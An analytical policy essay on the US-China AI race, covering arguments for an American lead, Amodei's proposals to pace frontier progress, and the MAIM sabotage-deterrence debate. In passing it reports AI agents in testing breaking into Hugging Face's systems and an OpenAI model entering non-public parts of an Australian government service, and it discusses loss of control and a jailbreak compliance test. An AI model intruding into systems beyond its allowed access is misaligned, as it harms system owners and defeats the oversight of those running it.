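Anthropic's case against the Chinese Communist Party starts with the party's current uses of AI, including censorship, hacking and mass surveillance in Xinjiang. Dictators have always needed people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse, but AI could remove that limit. Aschenbrenner adds that robot soldiers and police that obey one man would end the risk of a coup, so a dictatorship could become permanent.

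Ding shares the concern about surveillance, but he objects to the inference that repression will become entrenched around the world if China keeps pace in AI. He quotes scholars who compare this fear to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy. He also doubts that countries will have to choose between an American and a Chinese system, since the American company Perplexity has offered its customers Chinese models.

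Repression at home is also incomplete evidence of aggression abroad. Aschenbrenner cites China's threats against Taiwan, which are more direct evidence, but he admits that he does not know the party's intentions. Jervis held that the choice between firmness and reassurance depends on the adversary's intentions.

The other half of the premise, that the United States would not abuse its power, gets less attention. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone with superintelligence would feel a "terrible temptation" to use it to crush opposition, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition will hold. But that tradition depends partly on presidents needing the consent of soldiers and officials, and a president with a perfectly obedient robot army would not need it either. The case for a strategic monopoly therefore requires trusting every future American government that holds one. A limited lead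 requires less trust, because other states keep some means of resisting.

The leading country must also be able to trust its own AI systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to overcome all other forms of power.

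### Premise 4: A lead buys time for safety and better terms

Developers may need to stop at a dangerous point and check whether they can control what they have built. Aschenbrenner suggests that a six-month delay might be necessary in the middle of the intelligence recursion. If China kept going during that delay, the United States would still be 18 months ahead if it had started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if it had started with a two-month lead. Six months is nearly all of the lead by Epoch AI's late 2026 estimate and twice the lead by Raschka's.

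Anthropic adds that close competition pushes companies to release models before testing them and makes governments afraid to regulate. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer that careful developers lead, but they don't establish that a longer lead makes a developer more careful.

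Ding is not convinced that it does. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more competitors sometimes raise the danger and sometimes lower it. This result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it only partly addresses Anthropic's argument. A more direct problem is that American companies also race each other. A company two years ahead of every Chinese laboratory may be only two weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, so the national lead gives it no reason to wait.

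The bargaining argument is that China will accept limits once it knows it cannot win. Aschenbrenner would wait until an American victory was clear, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules and non-proliferation. Anthropic likewise expects safety talks to go best when the United States is far ahead. But Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

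If the United States could disarm China at will, China would also have no way to enforce the promise of non-interference in Aschenbrenner's offer, so Chinese leaders would do better to bargain or resist before that point. Ding expects tighter export controls to undermine cooperation on safety, especially if future agreements depend on chips that can report how their owners use them.

### Premise 5: The rival will not respond in ways that cancel the gain

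Anthropic's best argument here is that China lacks the means to respond. Beijing has spent heavily on chips for years, but its chipmakers remain far behind. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name the shortage of compute as a main constraint, while officials and state media call the controls futile. Ding thinks the controls may speed up the development of China's chip industry over a decade or more, which is a serious drawback if AI takes that long to affect national power.

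Aschenbrenner himself predicts an all-out Chinese effort once China's leaders understand AGI, and he warns that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A rival that expects to be powerless in a year has a reason to act now, by war or by sabotage.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, turns this into a general objection. If superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and governments know it, a race makes war between great powers more likely. A race also raises the risk of losing control of AI, and the winner's concentrated power threatens liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust problem like the Stag Hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma.

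Whether they are right depends on how bad winning could be. In the earlier example of a greedy state, arming alone was worth 5 and mutual restraint 4. Suppose that winning an AI race alone is also worth 5, but has a probability *q* of causing a disaster, which would make it worth 0. Its value is then 5(1 − *q*), which falls below 4 once *q* is more than 20%. Someone who puts the risk at 5% will still want to race if the other side holds back. Much of the disagreement over racing is therefore about *q*, and governments that estimate it differently assign different payoffs to the same choices.

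Jervis's two variables suggest that a rival would feel most threatened when offence has the advantage and offensive arms look the same as defensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break in, and a data centre looks the same from outside whether it is used to design medicines or weapons. Inspectors inside the laboratories might be able to tell the difference, but it would not show up in satellite images.

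Whether AI favours offence or defence is less clear. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws by itself. Firefox's makers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, which favours defence. Ding doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. But a Chinese security analyst compared the release to the other side mounting a Gatling gun while China was still sharpening swords. If AI could also find submarines and stop missiles, offence would have an enormous advantage, and the rivalry would resemble the most dangerous of Jervis's four worlds.

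This puts the first premise in tension with the last. The more decisive the power AI could provide, the more reason a rival has to stop the leader from getting it. If AI's military effects are slow and modest, the rival has less reason to take risks, but the leader also gains less by racing.

China's conduct so far is consistent with both ambition and fear. It has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, its armed forces hope to overtake the American military through AI, and its companies have found ways around export controls. Some of the largest chip programmes began years before the controls, so the controls cannot have prompted them.

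### The dispute over pacing

In September 2026 the debate shifted from whether the United States should lead in AI to how fast it must move to lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower progress in AI capabilities for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

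In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause in November because he thought authoritarian states must not "build AI first". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each laboratory, that companies in democracies agree on limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordination could preserve the American lead. He also wanted to keep export controls while the two countries talked about safety.

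Trump answered the September essay by saying that he wanted to keep America's lead and that winning would help deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some safety measures but said that losing the lead would threaten national security. Sacks told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. But some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, as Amodei notes in his essay.

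Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argued that there are two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or supplying the open-weight model on which everyone else builds, and that pacing harms both. Leavy thinks China already leads in the second, since users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. Requiring developers to be able to withdraw a model would rule out open-weight releases, because nobody can recall a downloaded file. This objection is stronger against the rules on release than against slower research, which need not stop a company from publishing the models it already has.

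Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, made the most detailed case that the United States can safely slow down. He defines pacing as running research below full speed while continuing to put AI to use. In his view, America's lead of a few months in models matters less than its advantage of about nine to one in compute. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1, half of which China uses for research. If the United States matches that half unit, it has 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, 17 times China's 0.5. If three American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would still be 15 to 1.

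Parrack adds that haste had already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and that slower progress would give laboratories time to protect their models from theft.

His argument separates strength from speed, and its goal is closer to sufficiency, meaning enough compute in reserve to match a rival's research and defend against its AI. But the reserve helps only if American companies and armed forces can use it, which Ding describes as a slow process. A single American laboratory also has only about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and China could narrow that gap by pooling its chips in one project.

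The plan depends most of all on export controls that hold for years, and China has strong reasons to want them lifted. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal on pacing. That would be compellence, which the nuclear record suggests is harder than deterrence.

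## The alternative to racing: deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state has a reason to act first if it expects a rival to overpower it soon. Most arguments for racing treat this incentive as a danger to manage, but *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that it could prevent the race. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out in March 2025.

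Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state has reason to stop any other state from building a superintelligence. If the builder loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the builder keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Stopping the project also looks feasible, because advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide and that nobody can currently defend against the fastest missiles. A state that bids for dominance should therefore expect rivals to disable its project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and they thought in 2025 that it already existed.

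This argument implies that a government will find it unusually hard to reassure its rivals. If it proves that it can control its AI, they have less reason to fear an accident but more reason to fear domination.

### The strategies the paper rejects

Some people want no limits on AI developers, chip sales or the release of models. They argue that wide access is safe because AI helps defenders more than attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that attackers have the advantage where it matters most. A cure for an engineered virus takes far longer to develop than the virus takes to spread, and power and water systems can run for years on software with known flaws.

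Others propose a voluntary moratorium, in which every major power stops developing AI once its models show dangerous abilities such as hacking. The paper objects that armed forces want those abilities, and that without a way to check compliance, each power would suspect the others of continuing in secret.

The remaining strategy is to seek a monopoly, and the paper's example is the Manhattan Project for AI that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed in 2024. Satellites could easily spot such a facility, many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would act before it succeeded. The paper describes the project's stated goal as a strategic monopoly, which is stronger than the commission's own wording.

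A tree of possible outcomes supports this last objection. If China sabotages the American project, the conflict escalates. Otherwise, one of the two countries pulls ahead and begins an intelligence recursion. If that country loses control, everyone dies. If it keeps control and builds a superweapon, it crushes the other. If the United States leads and keeps control but gets no superweapon, the balance of power barely changes, but China still treats the attempt as a severe escalation.

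Supporters of a monopoly want only one of these endings. But the tree gives no probabilities, so the number of other endings doesn't show that the project is a bad bet. Hendrycks and colleagues judge that escalation is the typical outcome and that a full-speed recursion would probably escape control. They want governments to accept a risk of only about three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk above 10%.

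### How the threat would work

The paper sets out an escalating series of possible responses to a dangerous project: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and wider hostilities that can include targets unrelated to AI. A state that starts with the milder responses can show it is serious while its rival still has time to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

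The paper also proposes measures to keep the standoff stable. Each government should know what would trigger the other's response, so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Companies should build large data centres far from cities. Inspections should distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service, perhaps by using AI inspectors that report only a verdict and reveal no trade secrets. States should also agree not to harden their data centres against attack, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. The paper estimates that an underground data centre takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, so hardening would be slow anyway.

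The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What triggers the response** | A nuclear attack | A project that threatens to produce superintelligence |
| **When the response comes** | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| **How it deters** | By punishment | Mostly by denial |
| **What must stay vulnerable** | Each side's society | Each side's AI projects |

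The political scientist Michael Mazarr objects to the comparison, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that they use MAD only to explain the idea. They argue that MAIM does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and that it can deter even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. This fairly answers critics who judge MAIM by the requirements of MAD, but it also means that decades without nuclear war are not evidence that MAIM would be stable.

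MAIM keeps much of "peace through strength". It relies on credible threats, and the paper combines deterrence with efforts to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to stay competitive. Staying competitive includes adopting AI-enabled weapons and making advanced chips at home in case a crisis over Taiwan cuts off the supply. But the paper replaces the goal of superiority with a form of sufficiency, in which a state needs only enough strength to disable a rival's project.

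The threat also runs in both directions. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same three authors, asks how the United States might reasonably respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to a recursion.

### When racing stops paying

Whether the threat deters depends on how much sabotage harms the state that suffers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controlled lead is worth +10, losing control is worth −100, being sabotaged is worth −2 and holding back is worth 0. If the risk of losing control is 5%, racing without sabotage is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 4.5. If *s* is the chance of sabotage, racing is worth 4.5(1 − *s*) − 2*s*, or 4.5 − 6.5*s*. Racing is therefore worse than holding back once *s* passes about 69%.

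Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, objected that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged, because the programme is gone either way. In the example, being sabotaged would then be worth 0, the same as holding back. Racing would be worth 4.5(1 − *s*), which is more than 0 unless sabotage is certain, so the state might as well race.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) added in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably only delay a project. If the project still succeeds, racing is worth 2.5 (4.5 − 2) even when sabotage is certain, assuming the rival does not catch up during the delay.

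Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. Such a state would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would also push it towards safer ones. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, it would reveal its intentions, and others could justify stronger measures. In the example, if stronger measures lowered the payoff from being sabotaged to −10, racing would stop being worthwhile at a 31% chance of sabotage. But those measures are deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis thinks carries a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

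On the same numbers, persuasion could sometimes replace threats. If the risk of losing control is above about 9%, racing is worth less than 0 even without sabotage, so a government that believed the risk was that high would have no reason to race. But holding back is worth 0 only if the rival holds back too. If the rival races ahead, so that holding back is worth −10, a state should race even if it is certain to suffer sabotage, at −2. MAIM therefore needs the assurance Schelling described, that a state will not suffer for complying.

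### Thresholds and visibility

A threat works better if the other side knows what would set it off. Abecassis points out that AI improves gradually and across many skills at once, so a model trained to be better at programming is also likely to be better at AI research. A state could approach a threshold in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a large fleet of AIs doing fully autonomous research is a specific threshold, and that deterrence can work despite some ambiguity. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be.

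The reply is right that a threshold need not be exact, but this one is becoming harder to locate. By late 2026 AI was already helping to build its successors, and a foreign intelligence agency might not notice when people stopped making the important decisions.

A breakthrough could also come too fast for anyone to respond. Abecassis thought a recursion might leave rivals almost no time, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have a recursion taking months to years. They add that inspections would let states set earlier thresholds with more margin for error.

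Jason Ross Arnold doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress to use any threshold. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argued that chips and data centres are visible but better algorithms are not. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials in Washington by releasing R1, a model that had cost far less to develop than leading American ones. A state may miss such an advance and respond too late, or it may see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason.

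Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence has these problems, whether or not states adopt MAIM, and that inspections would reduce them. They are right that governments would fear surprises even without a doctrine, but a doctrine that makes sabotage the expected response makes each false alarm more dangerous. It is also unclear how the inspections would begin. According to the paper, the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish something it needs inspections to detect.

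Parts of the paper also conflict with each other. Its plan to keep AI from terrorists requires developers to protect their models from theft, while deterrence requires rivals to be able to spy on those developers and disrupt their work.

### Would a rival attack, and would it succeed?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments will be sure enough of the danger to act. Firing missiles at a data centre would be an act of war in response to AI training, which is normal business today. An attacker would also risk retaliation. In 2018 the American government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders may prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

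Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology. They expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But their own example of useful ambiguity supports Wildeford and Delaney, because if fear of a nuclear response protects the American power grid from cyberattack, it may also protect American data centres.

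The paper's historical examples also give it little support. It mentions that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. Its example of sabotage that did happen is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities. Hendrycks and Khoja also cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but in both cases Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

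The critics also question whether sabotage would work. Abecassis writes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the strategy games he took part in, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that developers' security is lax, that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile, and that protecting all of this would take significant time and effort and make the developer less competitive. Their reply makes it plausible that sabotage could delay a project, which may be enough for a rival a few months behind but not for one with no prospect of catching up.

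In December 2025, Oscar Delaney reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He estimated about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gave a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gave a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%, his estimate of the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months.

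By his own definitions, however, a six-month delay requires only the first two steps, and the chance of both happening is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also gives in. With the invented payoffs above, a 42% chance of sabotage would not deter a race, which would still be worth about 1.8. These probabilities are one researcher's estimates, and they leave out the possibility that the threat alone persuades the United States not to race.

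Delaney also separates the prediction that MAIM will happen from the recommendation to encourage it. Someone who accepts only the prediction might want the United States to harden its data centres and promise severe retaliation, which is the opposite of what the paper advises.

### Whether MAIM creates its own spiral

If a state learns that its rival is prepared to sabotage its data centres, it will want to hide and protect them. The rival may read the secrecy as preparation for a bid for dominance and get ready to attack sooner. As the spiral model describes, this can happen even if both states want only security. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

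Arnold describes a faster version, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. But expecting an attack does not always give a side reason to strike first. Destroying a rival's data centres does not protect one's own, because the rival's hackers and missiles are elsewhere. Striking first would bring a large advantage only if the rival needed its most advanced AI to strike back, which could become true as armed forces adopt AI.

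The ban on hardening deliberately keeps offence stronger than defence. If states also cannot tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work, they are in Jervis's doubly dangerous world. Reliable inspections would move them to his world where attack is still possible but there is some warning. MAIM without inspections is therefore much more dangerous than the full proposal, and it is the version that would exist by default.

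Some countries are less vulnerable to the threat of sabotage than others. Russia has little advanced AI to lose, so it may have more reason than China to sabotage others. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country in this position might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

Some researchers at RAND would make AI projects harder to attack instead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country total power. If he is right, protecting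 data centres would calm both sides, but if recursive self-improvement can give one country a decisive lead within months, the same protection would remove its rival's last way to stop it.

### What existed by December 2026

The United States and China had begun to build communication, one of the things MAIM needs. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held talks on AI in September 2026. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American one refers to "Super Intelligence", but this is Trump's name for AI in general and does not mean the talks are about superintelligence.

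The channel could help a government tell an accident from an attack. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A similar intrusion into a Chinese government system could look like covert sabotage. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. The next exchange was due in November, and neither government had announced a date by the 17th.

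Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Human involvement would matter in a sabotage crisis, because an automatic response could escalate the conflict before either leader had time to back down. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

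The September announcements provide for talks and warnings but do not set a threshold for dangerous AI projects, arrange inspections or limit the hardening of data centres. The outside evaluators that Amodei wants to place in American laboratories could do some of the inspecting, but China would learn nothing unless it received their findings and had reason to believe them.
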